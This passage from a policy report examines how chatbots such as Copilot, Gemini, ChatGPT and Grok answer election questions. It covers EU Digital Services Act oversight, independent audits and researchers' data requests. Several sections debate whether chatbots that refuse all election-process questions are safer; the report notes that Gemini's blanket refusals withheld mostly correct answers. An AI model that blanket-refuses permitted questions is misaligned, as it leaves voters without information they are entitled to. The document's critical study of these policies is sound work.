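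Deloitte also noted that Microsoft had no formal controls for monitoring its risk measures, including any metrics it tracked, and had not formally matched each measure to a control that someone could check. It recommended measurable controls by January or February 2025. Outside audits could have supplied a measurement in the meantime, but Deloitte lists only Microsoft's own documents as its information for Articles 34 and 35. It does not list the Bing Chat audit, although the DSA's recitals allow auditing firms to draw on studies by approved researchers.

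AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) says that outside researchers have much less information than the other parties when choosing what to study. It adds that nobody had made clear how their work was supposed to contribute to better risk assessments.

### Microsoft's rating of its own risk

Microsoft has prepared a risk assessment for Bing each year since August 2023. It summarises the later ones in its reports under the EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation. According to its September 2025 report (Microsoft, 2025), the second and third assessments both rated Bing's residual risk for civic discourse and elections, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, as "Low". The yearly schedule places the second assessment in 2024, the same year that the Commission suspected a breach.

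Microsoft (2026) repeated the rating in March. It also pointed out that Bing had received no alerts in the second half of 2025 through the Rapid Response System, which lets participants in the code flag urgent problems to companies during elections. Bing had received none during the German, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish elections earlier that year either. The lack of alerts is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. Outsiders can see and flag a post or a web page, but a wrong answer about a polling date appears on one voter's screen, and that voter has no reason to report it unless they know it is wrong.

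The summaries of the two reports also give no error rate for election questions and don't refer to an outside audit of Bing's generated answers. They mention that Microsoft works with outside experts, fact-checkers and research organisations. A fuller version of Microsoft's March 2026 report describes the main safeguard. When Bing's systems flag a question or a generated answer as likely to produce misleading information, they may withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Under the Bing Chat audit's categories, withholding the answer or changing the subject would turn some wrong answers into evasive ones.

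The lack of detail is common among large services. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examined the second set of risk reports, which companies published in November 2025, and found no substantive development in how the companies understood and handled risks to elections.

### Copilot leaves Bing

The half-yearly transparency reports mainly cover how a service moderates content. In its report for the months of the inquiry, Microsoft (2024) still counted Copilot as a feature of Bing. It recorded 88 cases in which it had restricted a user's access to Copilot, all because the user had tried to get around the safety systems. It gave no figures for wrong answers. Microsoft argued in a footnote that blocking or changing generated answers is generally not "content moderation" under the DSA, because users do not provide the answers and Bing does not host them. The company also said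 it tracks how often its filters block too much or too little, but it did not include the results.

Microsoft (2025) disclosed in its next report that it had launched Microsoft Copilot as a separate consumer service on 1 October 2024, and that the Bing report no longer covered the chatbot from that date. Bing kept its AI-generated search results. According to Microsoft's *Bing Transparency Report* (2025), the main text feature in the first half of that year was Copilot Search, which arranges search results into a generated page. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* lists the same feature for the first half of 2026. None of the four reports mentions elections.

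| Period | Generative features listed under Bing | Average monthly EU users of Bing |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | Copilot, Image Creator | 132 million |
| July–December 2024 | Copilot (until 30 September), Image Creator | 129 million |
| January–June 2025 | Copilot Search, Image Creator | 133 million |
| January–June 2026 | Copilot Search, Image Creator | 172 million |

The chatbot that the auditors had tested, and that the Commission had asked about, left the designated service about four months after the deadline for Microsoft's answers and before the date by which Deloitte wanted measurable controls in place. Nothing in the reports suggests that Microsoft made the change to avoid the DSA, and it might have had good commercial reasons for giving the chatbot its own website and app, but the legal effect is the same either way. Microsoft's *Report Summaries*, an index of its published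 reports, lists a 2025 DSA report for "MAI Copilot", apparently the consumer chatbot. That report belongs to a series that excludes designated very large services, according to Microsoft's *EU Regulation 2021/784 Terrorist Content Regulation (TCR) Transparency Report* page.

Microsoft must assess Bing's election risks every year, including those from Copilot Search, where a voter might ask about a registration deadline. Articles 34 and 35 do not apply to the Copilot app in its own right, because the Commission had designated no standalone chatbot before ChatGPT. The "Low" rating in Microsoft's later reports is for Bing and should not be taken to cover the app.

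### The proceedings on Grok inside X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, raises the same problem on a social network. xAI offers it as a separate app and website, and also inside X, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok on X to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that spread on the platform.

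The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its platform, including whether X sent it a risk assessment before launching functions with a critical impact. The Commission also extended an older investigation into X's recommender systems. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* notes that this investigation now covers X's planned switch to a Grok-based recommender system.

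The formal proceedings against X are a more serious step than the information requests to Microsoft, because they allow the Commission to find that a company has broken the law or to accept binding commitments from it. IT-Online reports that the Commission may also impose interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes. The evidence was also easier to obtain, because Grok's images circulated on X, where outsiders could find and count them, whereas the Bing Chat auditors had to generate every wrong answer themselves.

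The Commission's announcement of its case against X lists the risks as illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to physical and mental well-being, so the case does not directly concern elections. A decision against X could still affect election chatbots, because the duty to assess a feature before launch is the same for every risk in Article 34. If X should have assessed Grok's image tools in advance, a search company planning to launch a chatbot before an election would struggle to argue that its launch was exempt.

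The Commission had issued no such decision by December 2026, when Vergnolle described the investigation as still under way, more than ten months after it began. The Commission opened an earlier investigation of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, for failings that included a misleading verification badge. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* identifies this as the first DSA decision to find a company in breach. At that pace, the Commission could not correct a chatbot's errors during an election campaign unless it used interim measures or the company acted voluntarily.

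Vergnolle also found that X had produced three yearly risk reports without mentioning Grok. She examined the legal and technical ties between X and Grok and concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should therefore have assessed it. She wants the Commission to define "related system" clearly enough that companies cannot choose to leave integrated products out of their assessments.

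The Commission's announcement refers only to Grok's functions within X. A false election date from the separate Grok app would fall outside the case as announced, even if the same model would have given the same answer on X. Vergnolle's argument might cover the app if its ties to X are close enough, and a similar argument could cover Copilot if the separate chatbot still depends on Bing's search results. If the Commission or the EU courts instead limit "related systems" to features on the designated service, a company could take its chatbot out of the risk assessment by moving it to a separate app, at least until the Commission designated that app too.

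## Repeated audits in many countries and the dispute over test conditions, 2024–2025

In the spring of 2024, while the Commission was questioning Microsoft about Bing, Democracy Reporting International (DRI) also began testing chatbots. DRI is a Berlin-based organisation that promotes democracy. It co-chairs the elections working group of the EU disinformation code under which Microsoft reports on Bing, according to its *Report March 2026* (2026). The Bing Chat auditors had put hundreds of prompts to a single chatbot, whereas DRI asks several chatbots at most 22 questions, grades the answers by hand and repeats the test at other elections. A small team can collect the answers within a week, and partner groups in Ghana and Senegal have taken part.

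### The 2024 European Parliament election

Democracy Reporting International's first audit, *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024), tested Copilot, Gemini, the free ChatGPT 3.5 and the paid ChatGPT 4. It asked each chatbot ten questions in ten languages about ten member states, which gave 400 answers. Six questions were mostly practical, such as how to register, how to vote by post and where to complain. The other four asked whether the election would be free and fair, and which party suited a voter worried about immigration, climate change or the economy.

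Graders marked answers green, yellow or red, and took possible harm into account. Most member states register voters automatically. A long explanation of registration that left this out got a yellow mark, because a voter might conclude that voting was too much trouble, but one that mentioned it only at the end still got a green. Vague answers also got a green if they contained no errors.

By that standard, 260 answers were acceptable, 64 were partly wrong and 31 were wrong, and in 45 cases the chatbot gave no answer. Copilot and Gemini each gave 12 wrong answers out of 100, ChatGPT 3.5 gave five and ChatGPT 4 gave two. Gemini named the wrong election day in four languages. DRI deliberately let some questions rest on a false premise to see how the chatbots would react. When asked how to vote by post in Portugal, where voters can't, three of the four explained the procedure anyway.

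DRI inferred that the companies had not carried out the rigorous risk assessment that the DSA requires, but wrong answers alone can't establish that. Of the four chatbots, only Copilot then belonged to a designated service, so the Article 34 duty to assess risks did not apply to ChatGPT or the Gemini app.

Google told Democracy Reporting International (DRI) that it would restrict Gemini's answers. To check, DRI asked five of the practical questions again in the same ten languages on 22 and 24 May, testing ChatGPT 4o instead of 3.5 (*When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, 2024). Gemini now refused all 50 questions and sent users to Google Search.

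Copilot's wrong or partly wrong answers on those five questions also fell, from 21 to 11, mostly because Microsoft had made the chatbot refuse more often. It refused 20 of the 50 questions, including all those in English and Portuguese. Among the questions it did answer, the share with an error fell from 42% to 37%. ChatGPT 4 and 4o refused one question between them, and gave 14 and 12 answers with errors, respectively. Both still explained how to vote by post in Portugal.

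DRI changed "misinformation" to "disinformation" in the title of the follow-up, arguing that a company that knows about false answers and doesn't act accepts their spread. This is a fair complaint about negligence, but most people use "disinformation" only for deliberate deception.

### Germany, Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka

The European test of 2025 took place in Germany, a month before the federal election in February. *Inconsistent and Unreliable* (Weinmann and Allen, 2025) covers six chatbots, adding Grok, the search chatbot Perplexity and a paid version of ChatGPT called Turbo to those tested earlier. DRI asked 15 questions about the electoral process and seven about politics, in German and English. Gemini and Copilot refused every process question. The other four chatbots each gave 30 answers to these questions. Grok and ChatGPT Turbo each got two wrong, ChatGPT 4.0 six and Perplexity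 ten.

Weinmann and Allen put the share of false or misleading answers at 16% in German and 7% in English. Those percentages match the chatbot totals only if they include the refusals by Gemini and Copilot. Without the refusals, about 14 of 60 answers in German (23%) and 6 of 60 in English (10%) were wrong. The published percentage therefore understates the risk for German voters using a chatbot that did answer.

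In November 2024, Democracy Reporting International (DRI) and a Ghanaian group, DAI-Africa, put 11 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in English and four Ghanaian languages. DRI's *Bots on Ballots* reports that 24% of the answers were correct, 11% were partly correct and 46% were wrong. The rest were refusals. ChatGPT answered 8 of the 11 questions correctly in English and none in Ga, a language of the Accra region.

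Sources disagree on when the Senegal test took place. AfricTivistes, a pan-African civil society group, ran it with DRI, putting 14 questions in French and Wolof to Copilot, Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o mini. AfricTivistes' *AI in Elections and the challenge to information integrity* (2025), a notice from April 2025, dates the test to October 2024, a month before the legislative election. A second notice, AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* (2025), and the project page, AfricTivistes' *Bots Do Lie* (2025), date it to April 2025, five months after the vote. The earlier date seems more likely because the first notice is the oldest account, and the results slides, AfricTivistes' *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions*, also say the questions were asked before the election.

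Of the 140 responses in Senegal, 30 were correct, 25 partly correct, 37 wrong and 8 off topic, and in the other 40 the chatbot did not attempt an answer. The slides' figures work out to 8 wrong answers for ChatGPT-4o mini, 9 for Claude and 10 each for ChatGPT-4o and Copilot. These figures don't support the two notices, which rank 4o mini last because of its frequent errors.

The next audit covered Sri Lanka, with data collected from 4 to 7 April 2025. The National Democratic Institute later adopted this test as its model, and Democracy Reporting International's *Biased by Design?* (2025) gives the full results. Sixteen of the 18 questions concerned the electoral process. Asked in three languages, they produced 48 answers per chatbot, of which Gemini got 5 wrong, Copilot 8, ChatGPT 9 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek 17. All four failed to identify the main candidates correctly. The election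 commission had no current list online, and the chatbots gave names from earlier elections instead.

| Election | Time of test | Answers graded for accuracy | Wrong or partly wrong | Refused by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | April 2024 | 400 | 95 (24%) | 34 of 100 |
| European Parliament, follow-up | May 2024 | 200 | 37 (19%) | 50 of 50 |
| Senegal | October 2024 or April 2025 | 140 | 62 (44%) | 26 of 28 |
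| Ghana | November 2024 | 220 | 57% | 40 of 55 |
| Germany | January 2025 | 180 | 20 wrong (11%); no total for partly wrong | 30 of 30 |
| Sri Lanka | April 2025 | 192 | 59 (31%) | 0 of 48 |

The first row includes the four political questions, which DRI graded on the same colour scale. The last column is more informative than the error column. The error percentages are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the questions, languages, chatbots and grading scale all changed between tests, and refusals lower the percentages.

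### How Gemini stopped refusing

A single test of Gemini would have given a clear but misleading result. Testing it only in Germany in January 2025 would have suggested that Google had settled on refusing election questions. Less than three months later, Gemini answered every question DRI asked about Sri Lanka, some of them incorrectly.

Democracy Reporting International suggests that Google had either changed its policy or applied it unevenly from country to country. Which explanation fits better depends on the date of the Senegal test, which is uncertain. If AfricTivistes asked its questions in October 2024, the results fit a change of policy in early 2025. If it asked them in April 2025, Gemini was refusing almost everything about Senegal in the same month that it answered everything about Sri Lanka, and uneven application seems more likely. In either case, later evidence fits a general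 move away from refusing. *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), Democracy Reporting International's review of the series, reports from informal checks that by October 2025 neither Gemini nor Copilot was still restricting its answers to election questions.

This is awkward for regulators. A company could truthfully describe a refusal policy in its yearly risk assessment and drop it a few months later, and an outside audit from the winter would still seem to confirm that the policy was in place. Even if the company had to assess such a change beforehand, outsiders might not notice it.

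The change was not as clearly bad for voters as DRI suggests. Since its first report, DRI has recommended that chatbots refuse questions about the electoral process and refer voters to the authorities, because a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere. That is plausible for voters who know where to look. In Sri Lanka, Gemini gave 37 correct answers, 6 partly correct and 5 wrong. Refusing every question would have prevented the 11 flawed answers but also withheld the 37 correct ones. That may be justified if one of the 11 could lead somebody to lose their vote, but it depends on which answers were flawed and how good the alternative source is. Sri Lanka's election commission had no up-to-date list of candidates on its site.

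### What 14 to 18 questions cannot support

Small samples make comparisons especially unreliable. DRI found "a clear linguistic inequality" in Sri Lanka, where 21.9% of answers in both Tamil and English were false or misleading, against 17.2% in Sinhala. The difference is 14 answers out of 64 in each of the first two languages against 11 out of 64 in Sinhala. In Senegal, 47% of answers in Wolof contained errors, against 41% in French, a gap of four answers out of 70. Either gap could easily be due to chance. In Ghana, 8 out of 11 answers were correct in English and none in Ga, a gap too wide to attribute to chance even with so few questions.

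Copilot and ChatGPT differed by only one wrong answer in Sri Lanka, too small a gap to help a voter choose between them. DeepSeek's 17 errors against Gemini's 5 probably do reflect a difference on these questions, though the 48 answers came from 16 questions asked in three languages, so they provide less information than answers to 48 different questions would.

The findings on bias rest on even less evidence. In Sri Lanka, DRI asked two political questions and graded 66.7% of Copilot's answers as biased, which is four answers out of six. In Germany, it asked seven and graded 12 of ChatGPT 4.0's 14 answers as biased, after finding chatbots largely neutral the year before. This does not necessarily mean the chatbot became more partisan, because the grading criteria also changed. In 2024, a generic reply counted as neutral, but in 2025 an answer counted as biased if it left out the positions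 of several main parties. Most of the omissions concerned two parties on the left. Voting advice needs longer, separate tests, which other groups have since run in the Netherlands and Hungary.

A short list of questions is also bad at catching occasional mistakes. A chatbot that gets 17% of such questions wrong would still answer 16 of them without an error about one time in 20. DRI generally recorded only one answer from each chatbot to each question in each language. Bing Chat had given right and wrong answers to the same question in 2023, so a single wrong answer may be an error the chatbot makes consistently or one the next user won't see. Like the Bing Chat audit, the reports don't give a rate of agreement between graders.

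Some conclusions don't need a large sample. One wrong election date proves that a chatbot can give one. Fifty refusals out of fifty leave little doubt that a filter works, because filters tend to block nearly everything or very little. Three chatbots invented the same postal vote in Portugal, and ChatGPT 4 did so again after DRI had published the mistake, which is enough to show a problem that the company could have fixed.

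### The 2024 German state elections and Google's objection

AlgorithmWatch instead tried to overcome small numbers with automation. With a British partner, CASM Technology, it tested chatbots before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg on 22 September. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports 817 prompts on 14 topics and 598,717 answers over about two months, or more than 9,000 answers a day.

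The grading had improved since 2023. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, the interim report (Marsh, 2024), listed "caution" as a category that could apply to an accurate answer, so a correct date with advice to check it no longer counted as evasion.

AlgorithmWatch could automate visits to the Copilot chatbot, but Google and OpenAI used technical barriers to prevent this on theirs, so it queried Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o through the developer interface. Through it, about 14% of GPT-4o's answers and about 30% of GPT-3.5's were inaccurate. Gemini's share of inaccurate answers was 45% before the first two elections and 60% before Brandenburg's.

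According to Marsh, Google replied that people use Gemini through its app or website. The company argued that the answers could not have been reproduced there and that Gemini had blocked election questions as intended in Google's own tests. OpenAI did not respond.

An American test from January 2024 is open to the same objection. The AI Democracy Projects brought together more than 40 people, including state and local election officials, journalists and AI experts. They used a purpose-built software portal to query GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral (Mufarech, 2024, *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows*). Overall, the testers judged just over half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to The Daily Beast's *Study Finds AI Models Gave False, Harmful Answers About Elections*.

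The testers compared these answers with the companies' promises. OpenAI had pledged that month to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org, an official source, and Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the GPT-4 answers mentioned the site. But a company can add such a referral to ChatGPT without adding it to the model that a portal queries. Similarly, in mid-February, after the test, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to its chatbot Claude would bring up a pop-up linking to a voter information site. A portal that returns only the model's text would not show the pop-up, even if the feature worked well in Claude.

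### What differs between the app and the interface

A chatbot app adds several layers between the user and the model. The app may search the web, and the company usually adds hidden instructions, which might give today's date, set the tone or tell the model to keep out of party politics. Filters then check the question, the draft answer or both, and can replace the reply with a stock sentence such as Gemini's "I'm still learning how to answer this question". Someone who uses the developer interface may get the model without any of this. They write their own instructions, decide whether to turn on web search and choose settings such as how random the wording is.

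These layers matter a good deal for elections. AlgorithmWatch found that the GPT models often gave outdated information and invented full names for the BSW, a new left-wing party known by its initials. A web search might have prevented these mistakes. Fewer than 6% of the answers from Gemini and the GPT models came with links, compared with 93% of Copilot's.

Auditors still have good reasons to use the programming interface. It lets them ask thousands of questions a day, repeat them and fix the model version, which the apps often conceal. Automating visits to the app can go badly wrong, as the Bing Chat auditors found in 2023. It is also uncomfortable when a company blocks automated tests of its app and then dismisses a test of its model for not using the app. AlgorithmWatch argues that researchers need better access to the real product.

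### Which findings survive

Google was right on this narrow point. AlgorithmWatch conceded in its final report that the Gemini chatbot in a browser was "extremely effective" at blocking election questions, so ordinary users should not have encountered the errors. DRI's independent tests support this, as Gemini refused every process question in German in both May 2024 and January 2025, before and after the state elections. The error rates of 45% and 60% are therefore almost no evidence of what voters in Thuringia or Brandenburg read.

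In its review of 2025, Democracy Reporting International cites AlgorithmWatch's interim report as evidence that Gemini and Copilot were inconsistent in blocking answers, especially through the developer interface. AlgorithmWatch had tested Copilot in the chatbot and Gemini through the developer interface, and the summary does not mention that Gemini's app blocked the questions.

The Gemini result does apply to the underlying model, and therefore to other companies' products that use it without adding search or a filter. It also shows how much Google relied on the filter to prevent errors. AlgorithmWatch asked why Google did not apply the same filter to the interface, and whether the errors might appear as Google added Gemini to other services, including search.

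When Google did let Gemini answer, however, the 2024 interface results proved far too pessimistic as a forecast of how the unfiltered app would behave. In Sri Lanka it got 5 of 48 process questions wrong, the best result of the four chatbots. The election, the questions and probably the model version were different, and the consumer chatbot could search the web, so nobody can tell which of these explains the improvement.

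Error rates from the two channels are not comparable. AlgorithmWatch estimates that 5–10% of Copilot's answers contained clear factual errors, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. Copilot could search the web and had already blocked many of the questions, so its lower error rate is not evidence that it was the better model.

AlgorithmWatch got its strongest result from Copilot, the product it could test as voters used it. It reported its first findings to the companies, then used the Brandenburg election to check whether anything had changed. Copilot went from blocking about 35% of questions to about 80%, while AlgorithmWatch saw no change in the other products. Microsoft may have planned this anyway, but the timing and the lack of change elsewhere make it likely that the audit had an effect. This is much better evidence than the 2023 retest, which used only 20 prompts. The improvement was uneven,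 since Copilot blocked some kinds of question about parties and candidates only 2% of the time. According to DRI, the improvement had disappeared by October 2025.

The AI Democracy Projects' result remains valid as election officials' judgement of what five models produced in early 2024. It doesn't measure how often ChatGPT or Claude misled American voters, and the missing referrals to CanIVote.org don't show that OpenAI broke its promise to provide them in ChatGPT.

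Auditors could settle most of this dispute by testing a small sample of prompts in the app by hand. An auditor who runs thousands of prompts through the interface can type 200 of them, chosen at random, into the app during the same days. If the app blocks all 200, the auditor can be fairly confident that it answers fewer than 2% of such prompts. If it answers half of them, the auditor can compare those 100 answers with the ones from the interface.

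### The 2026 monitoring guide

The National Democratic Institute's guide for election observers, published in January 2026, draws on this experience. Two members of its advisory group work for DRI and one for AI Forensics. Besides the basic steps of using fixed questions, saving the answers and running tests at nearly the same time, the guide recommends finding out beforehand which chatbots people in the country use and for what. It adds questions about how far voters can trust their electoral institutions and what rights they have. It also recommends that observers settle their categories in advance, perhaps after a pilot, and publish the limits of their data.

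The method works best for refusals. Observers record each refusal, the reason the chatbot gives and where it sends the voter. They also collect the company's published election policy and flag answers that don't match it, for instance when the chatbot applies a rule in one language but not in another. This would catch results like DRI's May 2024 finding that Copilot refused everything in English but not in German.

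The guide offers little help with the dispute between AlgorithmWatch and Google. Its chatbot chapter covers consumer products and suggests screenshots, which points towards testing in the app, but it doesn't tell observers to avoid the developer interface or to record which channel they used. Recording the model version is not enough, because the same model can be filtered in one channel and not in the other. It would help if observers also recorded the channel, whether web search was on, whether the account was free or paid, and the location. The chapter also doesn't ask them to repeat questions or have a second person grade a sample, though doing both would take a small team only a few extra days.

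The suggested timetable is a test every three months in the nine months before an election, but chatbots can change faster than that. Gemini went from refusing a third of DRI's questions to refusing all of them in about six weeks, and Copilot's blocking more than doubled between August and late September 2024. Policies can also change during a test. While States United was conducting its American study, *AI and Elections*, Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links from about 2 February 2026, apparently more for election questions than for others. Asking five questions every week between the full tests would catch most such changes. Observers are expected under the guide to adapt their questions as the campaign progresses, so they also need a core set that stays the same to determine whether the chatbot itself has changed.

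The guide also advises observers to share their findings with the companies, hoping they will correct errors before the vote. The experience with Google and Microsoft in 2024 suggests this can work. But DRI publishes its questions in full and reuses many of them, so a company could correct its chatbot's answers to those questions and little else. Observers who plan to test again should keep some questions unpublished.

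## Requests for company data under Article 40

Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, vetted researchers can request internal company data to study systemic risks or the measures companies take against them. Logs from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI could show what outside auditors can't see, such as how many people ask about an election, in which languages, and how often the chatbot refuses to answer.

AlgorithmWatch has invoked Article 40(4) twice, in February 2024 for Bing's chatbot and in October 2025 for Google's AI Overviews. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference in Hamburg that national coordinators had approved no applications by 16 September 2026. Neither request can therefore have produced data under Article 40(4) by then.

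### The 2024 request about Bing's chatbot

On 15 February 2024, AlgorithmWatch (2024) announced that it and AI Forensics would request internal data about election misinformation on Bing to learn how large the problem was and whether Microsoft's countermeasures worked, neither of which their 2023 audit could establish. AlgorithmWatch filed the request through Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, on 17 February, the day the researcher provisions were due to take effect. The European Parliament election was less than four months away.

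The authorities were not ready. Germany had not yet legally appointed the Bundesnetzagentur as coordinator and did not expect to until April. Marsh wrote in *Got Complaints?* that the Irish regulator would not be ready either, and that researchers still didn't know what they had to do to get a request approved. The Commission was meant to settle this in a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the DSA empowers it to adopt. It had planned to finish the act in early 2024 but did not adopt it until July 2025. The rules took effect on 29 October 2025, 20 months after AlgorithmWatch applied.

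In its later account of the 2024 request, AlgorithmWatch mentions the wait but does not mention receiving any data. It got some usage data from Microsoft that year, apparently through another route. Its comments on the draft delegated act refer to practical experience with an "Article 40(4)-style request under the DSA Election Guidelines". Those guidelines are non-binding, so anything Microsoft supplied under them was voluntary.

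Other researchers had no more success. For *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2025) sent requests about illegal content on large platforms to all 27 national coordinators between March and June 2024. They received no meaningful data. One authority refused to consider a request because it was not in the national language.

The procedure would have been too slow for the European election even if it had been working. The delegated act gives coordinators 80 working days to decide on an application. Under that limit, the decision on AlgorithmWatch's request would have been due no earlier than 7 June 2024, the second day of voting.

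### Who can apply, and with what

An applicant must belong to a research organisation, which the delegated act defines by reference to an EU copyright directive. Universities and research institutes qualify, and Halil and colleagues point out that civil society organisations also qualify if they conduct scientific research mainly to support their public interest mission. The conference talk that Bruns summarised described access as limited to academic institutions, which is narrower than the law. Still, a group that mostly campaigns or observes elections might struggle to show that it is a research organisation, and might have a better chance if it applied with a university.

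The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the delegated act itself, lists what the coordinator must check. Each researcher has to prove their affiliation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The application must also disclose the project's funding and describe:

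- the data, including their format and scope;
- why the research needs those data, and for what period;
- the risks to confidentiality, security and personal data, and how the researchers will reduce them;
- what the researchers will do with the data.

If the request includes personal data, the researchers also need a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and must show that they have assessed the privacy risks. If the same data are available elsewhere, they have to explain why that source is inadequate.

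Researchers cannot easily describe data they have never seen, so companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, especially data about the risks and countermeasures in their own risk assessments. Researchers may also ask for data that a catalogue leaves out, which matters because the catalogues are so far "highly superficial", according to the talk that Bruns summarised.

The delegated act's examples of what researchers can request include records of what individual users saw, results of tests that companies ran before launching a feature, and logs of changes to content moderation systems. None of the examples mentions chatbot conversations, but the list is open-ended. The test results and change logs would be especially useful to election auditors because they could show whether a company had measured its chatbot's accuracy before an election, and when it switched a filter on or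 off.

### From the application to the data

Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the company is established. The coordinator in the researcher's country gives only an initial opinion. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán decides on requests for data from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On its guidance page, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the regulator encourages EU researchers to apply first in their own country because most very large services are based in Ireland. It assesses only documents in English or Irish.

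If the coordinator approves the application, it grants the researchers vetted status for that project and sends the company a "reasoned request". The request states which data the company must provide, how, and by when. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, such as other data that would serve the same purpose.

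The coordinator then decides whether the company has backed up its objection, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already deal with it. A company can't refuse automatically for commercial reasons, which can only change how it provides the data, for instance by adding security conditions. A company that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator need not take part and isn't bound by the result.

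| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator in the company's home country | 80 working days, longer if justified |
| Ask for changes | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Company and coordinator | 40 working days |

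Together these limits come to nearly eight months, not counting extensions or public holidays. A company might also go to court. Matheson, a law firm that advises companies on the procedure, notes that if a company believes a researcher is entitled to no data at all, it may need to challenge the reasoned request through Irish appeal routes, within tight deadlines.

The coordinator also decides how the company delivers the data. For less sensitive material, the company may send files that the researchers store themselves. For sensitive material, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers analyse the data without taking copies. The environment's operator must log who uses it and provide enough computing power for the project. In both cases, the company must supply documentation, such as explanations of each field, and may not restrict the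 researchers' analytical tools unless the reasoned request does.

Some companies would prefer to run the analysis themselves. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one suggestion from meetings with platforms was for researchers to state their hypotheses and let the company test them. The paper warns against this, citing a study by Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election. Meta temporarily changed its algorithms during the study, and the published research did not disclose the change, so its platforms looked better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. An election study of a chatbot could go wrong in the same way if the company tightened its filters for the campaign and didn't tell the researchers.

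### The complaint and request about AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, so AlgorithmWatch did not have to show that the DSA covers them. In autumn 2025 it joined media associations, industry groups and other NGOs in a complaint to the Bundesnetzagentur. The alliance called AI Overviews a "Traffic Killer" for independent media, because users who read a summary may never visit the websites it draws on. AlgorithmWatch dates the complaint to September in its press release and to October in a longer article. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), confirms that the alliance filed the complaint.

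AlgorithmWatch was also concerned about accuracy. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that Google had said it would not show AI Overviews for news or political topics. Yet when the group searched for information about the German government in September, several summaries named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. By late October, summaries on political topics had become less common. AlgorithmWatch suggested that Google might have been responding to the complaint but acknowledged that there could be another reason. A log of Google's changes could show whether the complaint was the reason.

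AlgorithmWatch's data request was narrower than the complaint. The group asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. The data would be evidence about media pluralism but would not show how often the summaries mislead voters. The EPRS briefing cites an industry estimate that 58% of Google searches end without a visit to any link. That figure can't isolate the effect of AI Overviews, since many people would have stopped at the results page anyway. Google could compare similar searches with and without a summary, and the delegated act's list of data includes such test results.

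AlgorithmWatch applied for company data in the first week of the new rules. It filed the request with the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which could give only an initial opinion before the case went to Ireland. AlgorithmWatch's published accounts describe the filing but not a decision, so it is unclear whether the Irish regulator has refused the request or is still considering it.

### Applications and decisions by late 2026

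The best-documented decision so far is a refusal, also in an election case. Two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect, and for internal data such as reshares outside the platform, reported content and moderation guidelines. They applied as soon as the portal opened and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026, around the 80-day limit (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don’t succeed*).

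The application failed on five of the seven criteria, although two team members had taken part in a pilot project on the procedure. The members worked full time at universities, but the team had not proved its status because the supporting documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. The regulator also asked for more information on the team's independence from commercial interests, its data security, why it needed the data for the chosen period, and what it would publish.

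Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for part of this. They applied before the regulators had issued much guidance and relied on standards that had satisfied research funders. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure led by their institution and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This advice is sensible for a university, but following it is a serious burden for a small audit group. Pierri and colleagues add that funders often want evidence of data access before they pay for a project, while researchers often need funding to get through the application.

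Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, though some dealt with AI features. The Commission described the applications as under assessment, but at least one was not, because the Irish regulator had already refused the TikTok request. Matheson reported in 2026 that the regulator had not yet sent any company a reasoned request.

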